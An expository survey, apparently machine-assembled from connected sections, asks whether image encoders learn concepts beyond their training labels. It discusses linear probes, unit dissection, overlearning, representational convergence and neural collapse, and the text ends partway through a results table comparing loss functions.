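# Do vision models learn more concepts than their training labels require?

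## Representations, linear readouts and unlabelled concepts

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input and computes something from it, most often a category such as "tiger cat" or "minivan". Researchers commonly train such a model on a fixed list of categories, called its label set. The best-known label set, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used these models for tasks outside the label set. They take a model trained on ImageNet and replace its last step with a simple classifier for flower species, aircraft types or the pose of an object. This often works well, but researchers still disagree about why it works and how much the original training contributes.

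### Encoder and classifier

An image classifier has two parts, a large encoder and a much smaller final classifier. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, produces 2,048 numbers per image. The largest model that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe in *DINOv3* (2025) produces 4,096. The final classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each category and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this step as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W holds the weights, b holds one offset per category, and softmax is the conversion to probabilities.

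In supervised training, the model receives a labelled image, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct label. The training program then adjusts the weights of the encoder and classifier together to lower that loss. Because the classifier only computes weighted sums, the encoder has to place images so that flat boundaries divide the training categories. Alain and Bengio note that the loss directly pushes the last layer to be linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. We should therefore expect a linear classifier to recover the training labels from the final representation, and any surprising result would concern categories that had no label.

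Training on a similarity objective uses no labels. The program makes several altered views of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and adjusts the encoder until views of the same image get similar representations. Wang (2024), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, writes this aim as Θ(X) ≈ Θ(X′), where Θ is the encoder and X′ is an altered copy of X. An encoder could meet this aim by giving every image the same representation, so practical methods add something to prevent that. Contrastive methods push the representations of different images apart. Siméoni and colleagues cut two large and eight small crops from each image and add a term that spreads out the representations within a batch.

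A model's training objective can be chosen separately from its architecture. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), for instance, includes one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and another trained contrastively without class labels. Comparing such a pair lets researchers study what the labels contributed while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Linear separability

Two sets of points A and B are linearly separable if some hyperplane w·x = b has all of A on one side, where w·x > b, and all of B on the other, where w·x < b. The hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector w gives the direction in which the sets differ, and b sets where the boundary lies along that direction. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet, and *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) uses this condition as its definition. The convex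 hull of a set is the smallest convex region containing it, which in the plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points.

Separability depends on the labelling as much as on the representation. Ben-Shaul and Dekel observe that the same representations can form clear clusters under one assignment of labels and be heavily intermixed under another.

Accuracy on held-out images, which played no part in fitting the boundary, is more informative than accuracy on the images used to fit it. In a space of d dimensions, a hyperplane can divide d + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. If each image is represented by 4,096 numbers, a hyperplane can therefore perfectly separate 4,097 images into any two groups, even groups chosen by tossing a coin. On new images, the coin-toss boundary would be right about half the time. Nearly every experiment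 in this field reports accuracy on held-out images.

High held-out accuracy does not imply exact separation, either. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes an earlier label-free model, evaluates its representations on ImageNet with a linear classifier but notes that the classes "may not be linearly separable". In a shortened training run, Siméoni and colleagues correctly classify 87.2 per cent of ImageNet images with a linear classifier. That is an excellent score, since guessing among 1,000 categories would get 0.1 per cent, but the categories still overlap. Authors who call categories "linearly separable" on such evidence usually mean approximately separable.

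Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure how close two sets of points, A and B, come to being linearly separable. They consider boundaries that keep every point of A on one side, and count the smallest number m of points from B that must fall on that side too. The score is 1 − m/|A|, where |A| is the number of points in A. For example, if every boundary that keeps all 100 cats on one side also puts at least 5 of 100 dogs there, the score is 0.95, and the best such boundary classifies 195 of the 200 animals correctly. The score is 1 only when the sets are exactly separable. Wei and colleagues also prove that rotating, shifting or rescaling the space, or stretching it along one axis, does not change the score. Exact separability therefore does not depend on how large the difference between the sets is.

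### How to read a concept off a frozen encoder

A linear readout is a linear classifier fitted on a frozen encoder's representations to predict a concept the researcher chooses. Most papers call it a linear probe, which is Alain and Bengio's name for it. They compare it to a thermometer, which measures something without altering it.

1. Freeze the encoder. The researcher removes the original classifier and leaves all remaining weights as they are. If the encoder could still change, the result would partly measure what it learned from the new labels.
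2. Extract representations. Each image passes through the encoder once. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026), this is also a way to save computation, since every later refit involves only a small classifier.
3. Fit a logistic regression. This finds the weights and offsets that give the highest probability to the correct concept labels. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no inferior local solutions in which the fitting could get stuck.
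4. Choose the settings on validation data. The main one is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the readout from fitting accidents of the sample. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) takes 50 training images for each ImageNet category, holds out a tenth of them to choose among three strengths, and then refits on all 50,000.
5. Test on new images. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, set aside 50 images per category for this purpose, and touch them neither in fitting nor in tuning.

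The recipe does not specify where in the network to take the readout, and the choice can change the answer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 readouts on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The usual readout uses the output of the last block. Readouts from other places were up to 10 percentage points more accurate, with larger gains on datasets where the usual readout made more errors. For a label-trained vision transformer with 307 million parameters, the usual readout averaged 66.0 per cent accuracy, and using the best place for each dataset raised that average by 4.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best places using test accuracy, so the gain is an upper limit on what to expect when choosing a place in advance. Even so, a poor readout from the last block is not good evidence that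 a concept is missing from the encoder.

No layer of an encoder can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog in a photograph is therefore already in the pixels, but training can make it easier to read out. When Alain and Bengio fitted linear readouts for the ImageNet categories at successive depths of a trained ResNet-50, the error on validation images was 99 per cent at the pixels and 31 per cent after the last block. In this debate, "learning a concept" generally means only making information accessible to a linear readout in this way. Measuring how much of that access came from training also requires an untrained baseline, in which the same readout is fitted to the same architecture with random weights.

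### Three kinds of unlabelled concept

An unlabelled concept is any category or attribute that no training label named. The term covers three rather different cases.

A label can include finer categories, as "cat" includes Siamese cats and "animal" includes cats. Supervised training gives all images under the coarse label the same target, so it does not require the model to distinguish between the finer categories.

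Images with different labels can share an attribute, such as colour or pose. For example, a sleeping cat and a sleeping dog share a sleeping pose, which the labels "cat" and "dog" don't specify. *PoseBench* (2026) looks for pose in the representations of vision models.

An unseen category is one outside the label set. To isolate such categories, Sariyildiz and colleagues started with the 21,841 categories of the full ImageNet collection and removed the 1,000 training categories, along with every broader category containing one of them. For example, they removed "cat" because "tiger cat" was a training category. They also excluded offensive categories and those with too few images, among others, which left 5,146.

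A concept's kind depends on the label set. Wang gives the example of blue shirts, blue dresses, red shirts and red dresses. Colour is an attribute that cuts across the labels "shirt" and "dress", while garment type cuts across the labels "blue" and "red".

A concept can appear in the training images without being labelled. A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a sofa, and the encoder processes both. When models are trained without labels on web images, the overlap between the training images and the concepts used to test them can be very large. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether the web collections used to train some models included images of their "unseen" categories, and they do not compare those models directly with the others. *DINOv3* deliberately trains on ImageNet-1K photographs without their labels, and batches made up only of these photographs account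 for 10 per cent of training.

The choice of training images can matter a great deal even when a model trains without labels. Siméoni and colleagues compared training on a raw pool of web images with training on a curated mixture, for the same number of steps. The score on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species, was 70.1 with the raw pool and 87.0 with the mixture. Success on an unlabelled category may therefore depend heavily on the training images, so a fair test of what labels teach has to account for the images as well as the labels.

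### What the labels require

Suppose that a training set contains cats, dogs, cars and lorries, and that the only labels are "animal" and "vehicle". An encoder that outputs two numbers per image might arrange the four categories like this:

| Category | Training label | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal | +1 | +1 |
| Dog | animal | +1 | −1 |
| Car | vehicle | −1 | +1 |
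| Lorry | vehicle | −1 | −1 |

The labels require only the first coordinate. A classifier that gives it a weight of 10, and the second a weight of 0, assigns the correct label a probability of about 0.99995 on every image. An encoder that output only the first coordinate would do exactly as well in training, but it would map every cat and every dog to the same point, so no readout, linear or otherwise, could separate them.

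The second coordinate is surplus to what the training labels require, and it doesn't affect the training loss. Yet the line where it equals zero separates cats from dogs without error. If the encoder shrank this coordinate from ±1 to ±0.01, cats and dogs would remain exactly separable, by the invariance that Wei and colleagues prove. In practice, a little noise in the representations could hide such a small difference, and a regularised readout might miss it.

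Even the full table does not make every concept readable. Wang counts a representation as linearly separable only if a hyperplane exists for every yes-or-no labelling of the underlying subclasses. Four subclasses allow 16 labellings, and the two coordinates above are enough to separate 14 of them. The other two are "cat or lorry" against "dog or car", and the same division with the answers swapped. The origin is the midpoint between cats and lorries and also between dogs and cars, so the convex hulls of the two groups meet and no line can separate them. Adding a third coordinate, equal to the product of the first two, would make both labellings separable.

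Real models rarely provide a clean test of whether an encoder learns more concepts than its labels require. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) finds that cats, dogs and cars occupy distinct regions in the representations of ResNet-50 and of MobileNetV2, a smaller network. But the models' ImageNet training labels include individual breeds of cat and dog, which already require the encoder to separate cats from dogs. The result is therefore little evidence of extra concepts. A better test needs labels coarser than the concept being tested, or a concept the labels don't cover.

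### Three views of the surplus

That the labels do not require the second coordinate leaves open whether training produces it anyway, and here there are three views.

- Training teaches more than the labels ask, because an encoder that has to recognise animals picks up features such as ears, fur and muzzles, which also happen to distinguish one animal from another.
- Training discards what the labels do not need, and late in training the images that share a label approach a single point, a tendency known as neural collapse.
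- The readout supplies the concept, because a linear classifier with thousands of numbers to draw on, and labelled examples to fit, can find a boundary that training did little to create.

Each of these views may be right about some models and some concepts, but they predict different results. If cats and dogs are both labelled "animal", the first view predicts that the gap between them survives training, the second that it shrinks, and the third that an untrained encoder separates them nearly as well as a trained one. For categories far from the label set, such as mushrooms or musical instruments, the question is how quickly features learned for animals and vehicles become less useful. Training on a similarity objective uses no labels to determine which differences a model discards, but it does teach the model to discard those produced by cropping and recolouring. In few-shot learning, a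 new category comes with only a handful of labelled examples, so a readout has little to build a concept from, and success suggests that the encoder is responsible. The views also differ on whether a successful readout proves that the model has the concept or only that someone who already has the concept can find it in the model's representations.

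## The view that training on labels teaches more than the labels

The argument for this view starts from the variety of the training images. In the example of cats, dogs, cars and lorries, one number per image was enough to separate "animal" from "vehicle", but the encoder has to compute that number from pixels, for animals in any pose, light or setting. No single colour or texture is found in all the animals and none of the vehicles, so to label the images well the encoder needs features that respond to fur, eyes, legs, wheels, windows and much else. Some of these features also differ between cats and dogs, so a linear readout can use them to tell the two apart.

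This argument is more convincing for the middle layers of a network than for the last ones. The encoder needs features such as fur to predict the label, but the last layer needs only the label. Finding unlabelled concepts in the last layers is therefore stronger evidence than finding them in earlier layers.

### Early reuse of ImageNet features

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from the late hidden layers of a network trained on ImageNet. They tested the features on SUN-397, a collection of photographs in 397 scene categories such as abbey, diner and stadium. With 50 training images per category, accuracy was 40.9 per cent, compared with about 0.25 per cent for guessing and 38.0 per cent for the best earlier method, which combined many hand-designed image measurements. On a collection of bird species, the features gave 58.8 per cent,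 against 56.8 for the best earlier method. Donahue and colleagues add in a footnote that the same network with random weights did about as well as hand-designed features, so the architecture was useful even before training.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, chose tasks progressively less like ImageNet classification. They fitted linear classifiers to the 4,096 numbers that OverFeat, another ImageNet network, produced for each image. At first, these classifiers did worse than the best hand-designed systems on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. They did better than those systems after the researchers added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. On flowers, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 80.7 for the best competitor. Some of the advantage therefore came from how they fitted the classifier.

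They also tested nine attributes of people in photographs. These attributes are further from what ImageNet's labels name, and the results were uneven. The measure was average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images that have the attribute first. The plain readout scored 82.2 for long sleeves, compared with 74.2 for a specialised system built on body-part detectors. For glasses it scored only 39.7, compared with 55.6 for the specialised system and 22.0 for random guessing. Glasses occupy few pixels and would rarely help to tell ImageNet's categories apart, which may be why the network represented them poorly.

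These experiments showed that label training produces reusable features, but ImageNet's labels already require fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of cat and dog. Razavian and colleagues describe ImageNet as more or less a superset of one of their test collections. The features were also less effective on scenes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the same architecture on 205 scene categories. The network trained on scenes got 50.0 per cent right, while a linear classifier on the ImageNet network's features got 40.8 per cent. The two networks were trained on different images as well as different labels, so the gap isn't due to the labels alone.

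### Object detectors in scene networks

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what the scene network had learned. Its labels named places, such as bedrooms and bookstores, and never objects. The researchers first deleted regions from correctly classified photographs, one at a time, always choosing the region that mattered least to the classification, until the network misclassified the scene. In the last versions it classified correctly, the bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96 per cent of bookstores.

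They then examined single units, meaning single channels of a layer's output. For each unit, they collected the 60 images that activated it most, cut each image down to the region that caused the activation, and paid workers to name the common theme. Of 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings and six to lamps, each to a different type. Another 115 detected no object. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels.

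We learn more from which objects the network detected than from how many. Across object classes, the number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurred in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with how many scene categories it was most useful for recognising. This fits the argument from varied images very well. The network learned about beds because beds identify bedrooms. It also shows the argument's limits, because Zhou and colleagues conclude that only objects informative for the scene task will emerge.

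Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a measurement instead of human judges. They marked where each unit in VGG-16, a larger network trained on 365 scene categories, responded most strongly, and compared these regions with maps of 1,825 concepts. A unit matched a concept if the area they shared was more than 4 per cent of the total area the two covered, which is a low bar. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

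One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", and many photographs of airfields show no plane. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. A simple threshold on its output separated planes from other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on planes and on everything else. A readout with one number and one threshold can learn little itself, so the encoder seems to have learned the concept.

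They also showed that the network uses these units. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four to zero reduced the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Setting the top 20 to zero reduced it to 53.5 per cent, where chance is 50, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell by less than one percentage point. A linear readout alone could not have shown that the network uses these units, because it can find information that the network never uses.

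Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the term "object detector" is still too strong. They examined a unit in AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and found that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, the unit detects monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the threshold that selected those 60 images missed about 95 per cent of the monarchs. At a lower threshold, chosen as the best compromise between hits and false alarms, over 99 per cent of the selected images were not monarchs. The best "bus" units in two scene networks did no better.

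Both sets of results can be true of the same unit, because most images don't show the object. Suppose that 2 photographs in 1,000 show planes, and that a unit correctly classifies 85.6 per cent of the planes and 85.6 per cent of the other images. It would pick out about 2 planes and 144 other images. Such a unit carries information about planes but is nearly useless for finding them. The information is enough for the question of what labels teach, and a linear readout can combine hundreds of such units.

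Studying single units can show whether training aligned concepts with individual units, which a readout cannot show. Rotating the whole representation mixes every unit with the others but leaves linear separability unchanged. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that a network's own units match human concepts better than the axes of a randomly rotated version do. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, although linear separability does not require it.

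It is less clear that the labels caused this. Bau and colleagues repeated their analysis on a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic pictures without labels. In one trained on photographs of kitchens, a middle layer had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. Evidently a network can learn object features from photographs alone, although the generator had a different architecture and task.

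### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019) present the boldest version of the view in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They argue that a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise attributes outside it, which they call "overlearning". They were concerned about privacy, because even if a phone sends a server only the model's representation of a photograph, the server might still recover information about the person that the model's training labels did not cover.

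Their labels were much coarser than ImageNet's, often with only two values. They trained each network on 80 per cent of the data and kept the rest for testing. They then fitted a second network to predict another attribute from the output of the last hidden layer, which held just 64 numbers per image. The four image tasks gave these results, in per cent:

| Training label | Accuracy on that label | Attribute read afterwards | Guessing the majority | Readout accuracy |
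|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (UTKFace photographs) | 90.4 | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Gender (FaceScrub photographs) | 98.8 | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Indoor or outdoor (Places365) | 91.4 | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4 | 31.0 |
| Identity (PIPA photo albums) | 77.3 | Whether two heads come from one photograph | 68.5 | 88.0 |

Tests on medical records, tweets and Yelp reviews also beat the majority guess.

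The identity result is the most striking in the table. The readout identified the right person out of 500 a third of the time, although knowing someone's gender only narrows the choice to about 250 people. The face networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and started from random weights, so their knowledge of faces could not have come from earlier training.

The scene result is weaker evidence. Song and Shmatikov built the indoor/outdoor network on AlexNet layers that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Donahue and Razavian's groups had shown that ImageNet features separate scene types quite well, so much of the 31.0 per cent may come from ImageNet's labels rather than the indoor/outdoor labels. Song and Shmatikov's definition of overlearning also excludes finer versions of the training label, and scene type looks like one, since kitchens are indoors and beaches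 are outdoors. With 200 images in each of 365 categories, a single guess would be right 0.27 per cent of the time. The reported baseline is 1.37 per cent, five times higher, so both scene figures may count an answer as correct when the true scene is among the top five guesses. Even so, the readout would beat guessing by a wide margin.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race, then tried to predict race from the classifiers' representations of faces of four races. Accuracy was 62.0 per cent after training on White faces only, 62.0 on Black, 60.9 on Asian and 60.8 on Indian, against 62.2 with the mixed training set. They take this as evidence that a model can learn to recognise attributes that its training data did not contain. But since removing all racial variety from the training images barely changed the result, training may have contributed little,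 and the representations may simply have retained information already present in the pixels. An untrained baseline would help to decide between these explanations, but their table does not include one.

The readout was also nonlinear, a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Such a network can recover groupings that no hyperplane separates, such as "cat or lorry" against "dog or car" in the earlier example. Song and Shmatikov note that their readout recovered far more from censored representations than the logistic regression in earlier work. A linear readout might therefore find less than their figures show.

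A second experiment comes closer to isolating what training contributed. The researchers kept the convolutional layers of a network trained on gender, attached new final layers, and retrained the whole network on a small set labelled for identity or race (2 to 10 per cent of the original data). For identity, this network beat one trained from scratch on the same small set by 7.0 to 15.1 percentage points. For race, the gain was only 0.3 to 4.7 points. Gender training appears to have taught the network something useful for recognising individuals, but less that was useful for recognising race.

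### Attempts to remove the surplus

If labelling well truly required general features, nobody could remove the surplus without damaging the model's accuracy on its own labels. Song and Shmatikov tried two methods of removal. In adversarial training, a second network D tries to predict the unwanted attribute s from the representation z, while the encoder E and classifier C learn to predict the label y and to defeat D:

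min over E, C of max over D of the average of [γ log p(s|z) − log p(y|z)]

A larger γ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. The other method maximises I(z, y) − βI(z, x) − λI(z, s), where x is the image and I measures how much information one variable carries about another. It rewards a representation for predicting the label and penalises it for retaining information about the image, with an extra penalty for information about the attribute.

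Adversarial training reduced identity accuracy only from 33.7 to 30.2 per cent, and race accuracy from 62.2 to 53.3. The information-based method reduced identity accuracy to 10.6 per cent. Song and Shmatikov then raised it to 16.4 by learning a transformation from the censored representation to that of a model trained on the attribute. They conclude that, for some tasks, a model may be unable to learn the label without overlearning.

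Their own results don't fully support this. For scenes, the information-based method cut the readout from 31.0 to 2.3 per cent, close to the majority guess, and the recovery step raised it only to 3.1. The network still classified 89.8 per cent of images correctly as indoor or outdoor, a loss of 1.6 points. Moderate adversarial training on the first convolutional layer of the FaceScrub gender network lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points. Retraining that network for identity then gained at most half a point over starting from scratch. At double the strength, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to the level of guessing. In these cases, ordinary training taught the network extra information that it largely didn't need to predict the label. The results are still compatible with the weaker view that training tends to teach more than the labels require, even if it doesn't have to.

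Song and Shmatikov conjecture that the tendency depends on the complexity of the training data. They suggest that when the images under each label come from many sources, such as many individuals, a simple solution no longer works and the network develops more general features. They trained one gender classifier on images of 50 people and another on the same number of images of 500 people. The representations of the 500-person network moved further from their random starting point. This is consistent with the conjecture, but the comparison did not measure whether identity or race became easier to infer from the representations, which would be necessary to test it.

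### The argument from convergence

A more general argument is that models trained in different ways end up with similar representations. If a network trained on labels arranges images much as one trained without them does, the arrangement can't depend much on the particular labels, and probably reflects many distinctions outside them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons, which extends the argument from varied images, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks and data leaves less room for models to differ.

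To compare two models, Huh and colleagues find each image's k nearest neighbours in both representations and compute the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, those that did well on a broad benchmark of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. In a comparison using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, better language models also agreed more with vision models.

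Part of this trend may be an artefact of measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of images, and their chance level grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of images. For measures that compare lists of each image's k nearest neighbours, the chance level is only k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 images. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best pair, which can raise the score by chance.

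Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image in one model is paired with which in the other, recomputing the score many times, and counting only similarity above what shuffling produces. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. The models still matched on which images are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the maximum over layers can itself make the global trend disappear, so global convergence remains an open question.

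Placing the same images near each other may be enough for two models to share an unlabelled concept. If images of Siamese cats are mostly near other Siamese cats in one model, and have nearly the same neighbours in a second, the breed will form clusters in the second model too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation, a separate claim about reality, unmotivated.

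It is harder to credit labels with the structure that vision models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner and Lam (2026) reduced the similarities between objects in 162 vision models to a few dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across models were easier to interpret and more closely tied to meaning than those found in only one model, but differences in training objective did not explain which ones recurred. Training objectives mattered more in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), where the similarity between label-trained models varied more across image collections than the similarity between models trained on images alone. Label-trained models may therefore resemble each other on some kinds of image but not on others.

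Huh and colleagues also report that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, aligned more closely with language models than the other vision models did. Further training on ImageNet's labels reduced this alignment.

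## The view that training discards what the labels do not need

In the example of cats, dogs, cars and lorries, predicting the labels "animal" and "vehicle" did not require the coordinate that separates cats from dogs. On the opposing view, training also favours removing that coordinate. Researchers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, and they usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under these conditions, giving all animals the same representation may be the easiest way to lower the loss further.

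### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image collections, including ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the images. The last-layer representations kept changing long after the networks had stopped making training errors. Representations of images with the same label drew together around their average, and the averages of different labels spread out evenly. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse and described four properties, two of which concern the representations.

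One is that the spread within each label vanishes. Let h be the representation of a training image, μ_c the average for label c, μ_G the overall average, and C the number of labels. Two matrices describe the spread:

Σ_W = the average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = the average over all labels of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W records how far images lie from their own label's average, and in which directions. Σ_B records the same for the label averages around the overall average. Collapse means that Σ_W approaches zero, and the usual measure of progress towards it is

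NC1 = (1/C)·Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the label averages differ and is zero in all others. NC1 is therefore a ratio of noise to signal.

The label averages also become equally spaced. Their distances from the overall average approach the same value, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from that overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of labels. Two labels end up at opposite points, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a thousand almost at right angles to one another. A fully collapsed ImageNet model would place Siamese cats as far from Persian cats as from minivans. No readout, linear or otherwise, could recover anything about a training image except its label.

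Researchers don't always train long enough to get near this state, and training that long doesn't always improve test accuracy. Across the 21 combinations of network and image collection, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training, but on ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks.

### NC1 in the animal and vehicle example

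Suppose cats lie at (1, g), dogs at (1, −g), cars at (−1, g) and lorries at (−1, −g), so g is half the gap between cats and dogs. The label averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Σ_W then has g² in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, while Σ_B has 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Their product is zero, so NC1 is 0 whether g is 1 or 0.01. NC1 does not detect the gap because the two label averages do not differ in the direction that separates cats from dogs.

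The gap affects NC1 only if some of it lies along the line between the label averages. If cats are at (1 + g, g) and dogs at (1 − g, −g), with cars and lorries shifted in the same way, NC1 is g²/2, which is 0.125 for g = 0.5, 0.005 for g = 0.1 and 0.00005 for g = 0.01. A line still separates cats from dogs without error at each of these values.

A tiny NC1 is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been lost, especially when the labels are coarse. Even if the representation has 2,048 dimensions, NC1 measures variation along only one direction when there are two labels, and along at most 999 with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) find that the small variation left after apparent collapse can still distinguish categories merged under one label. For models trained without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer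 in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explicitly restricts its definition of collapse to the directions that matter for a decision.

### Treating representations as free variables

The main theoretical explanation of collapse leaves out the encoder. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model in which the optimiser can set the representation of each training image directly, as if it were a free list of numbers. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, justify this by pointing out that modern networks have enough weights to produce almost any representations for their training images. The problem is then to choose the classifier's weights W, its offsets b and all the representations h so as to minimise

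average cross-entropy of (Wh + b) + penalties on the sizes of W, b and every h

A short argument shows why images with the same label must coincide at the minimum.

1. Take two images with the same label at different points p and q, and move both to the midpoint m = (p + q)/2.
2. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation, so the loss at m is no greater than the average of the losses at p and q.
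3. The penalty on size falls, because |m|² = (|p|² + |q|²)/2 − |p − q|²/4.
4. The total therefore falls whenever p and q differ, and no arrangement with any spread within a label can be the best one.

With cats at (1, 1) and dogs at (1, −1), the midpoint is (1, 0). Moving both classes there lowers the average squared length from 2 to 1 and doesn't affect a classifier that ignores the second coordinate. In this model, the penalty alone is enough to remove the distinction between cats and dogs, which the labels don't need.

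Zhu and colleagues prove that the best arrangements also have equally spaced label averages. Every other point where the slope is zero has a downhill direction, so an optimiser that can escape such points will reach collapse. In their experiments, networks collapsed under several optimisation methods, although *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the method matters.

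This calculation does not use the photographs, so replacing every picture with noise and keeping the labels would give the same solution. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) provides some evidence for this strong claim, noting that networks collapse even when researchers assign the training labels at random.

But leaving out the images also makes the model a poor guide to what real encoders discard. An encoder computes every representation from pixels with the same weights, so it can't move one image's representation without moving those of similar images. Cats and dogs look different, and an encoder has to learn to cancel that difference before their representations can coincide. Ordinary weight decay also penalises the encoder's weights, not the representations, so step 3 relies on a stand-in for the real penalty. The model also gives no position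 to an image outside the training set. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) includes the images and studies whether a two-layer network trained on a given dataset would collapse at its minimum.

### Loss functions that pack labels more tightly

The best evidence that tighter packing has a drawback comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine objectives. These included ordinary softmax cross-entropy, label smoothing (which sets the target probability for the correct label slightly below one), dropout (which randomly zeroes parts of the representation during training) and cosine softmax (which compares only the directions of the representation and the classifier's weights, not their lengths). The researchers then froze each network and fitted linear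 readouts to its last-layer representations of images from eight other collections.

To measure how tightly each network packed its labels, they used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two representations:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a label) / (average distance overall)

R² is 1 when every label has collapsed to a single direction. In the first version of the animal and vehicle example, R² equals 1/(1 + g²), so it rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as g falls from 1 to 0.1. R² therefore detects the shrinking gap that NC1 misses. These were the results, with accuracies in per cent and readouts shown for dishes of food, models of car and breeds of pet:

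| Objective | ImageNet | R² | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra weight penalty on last layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
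| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

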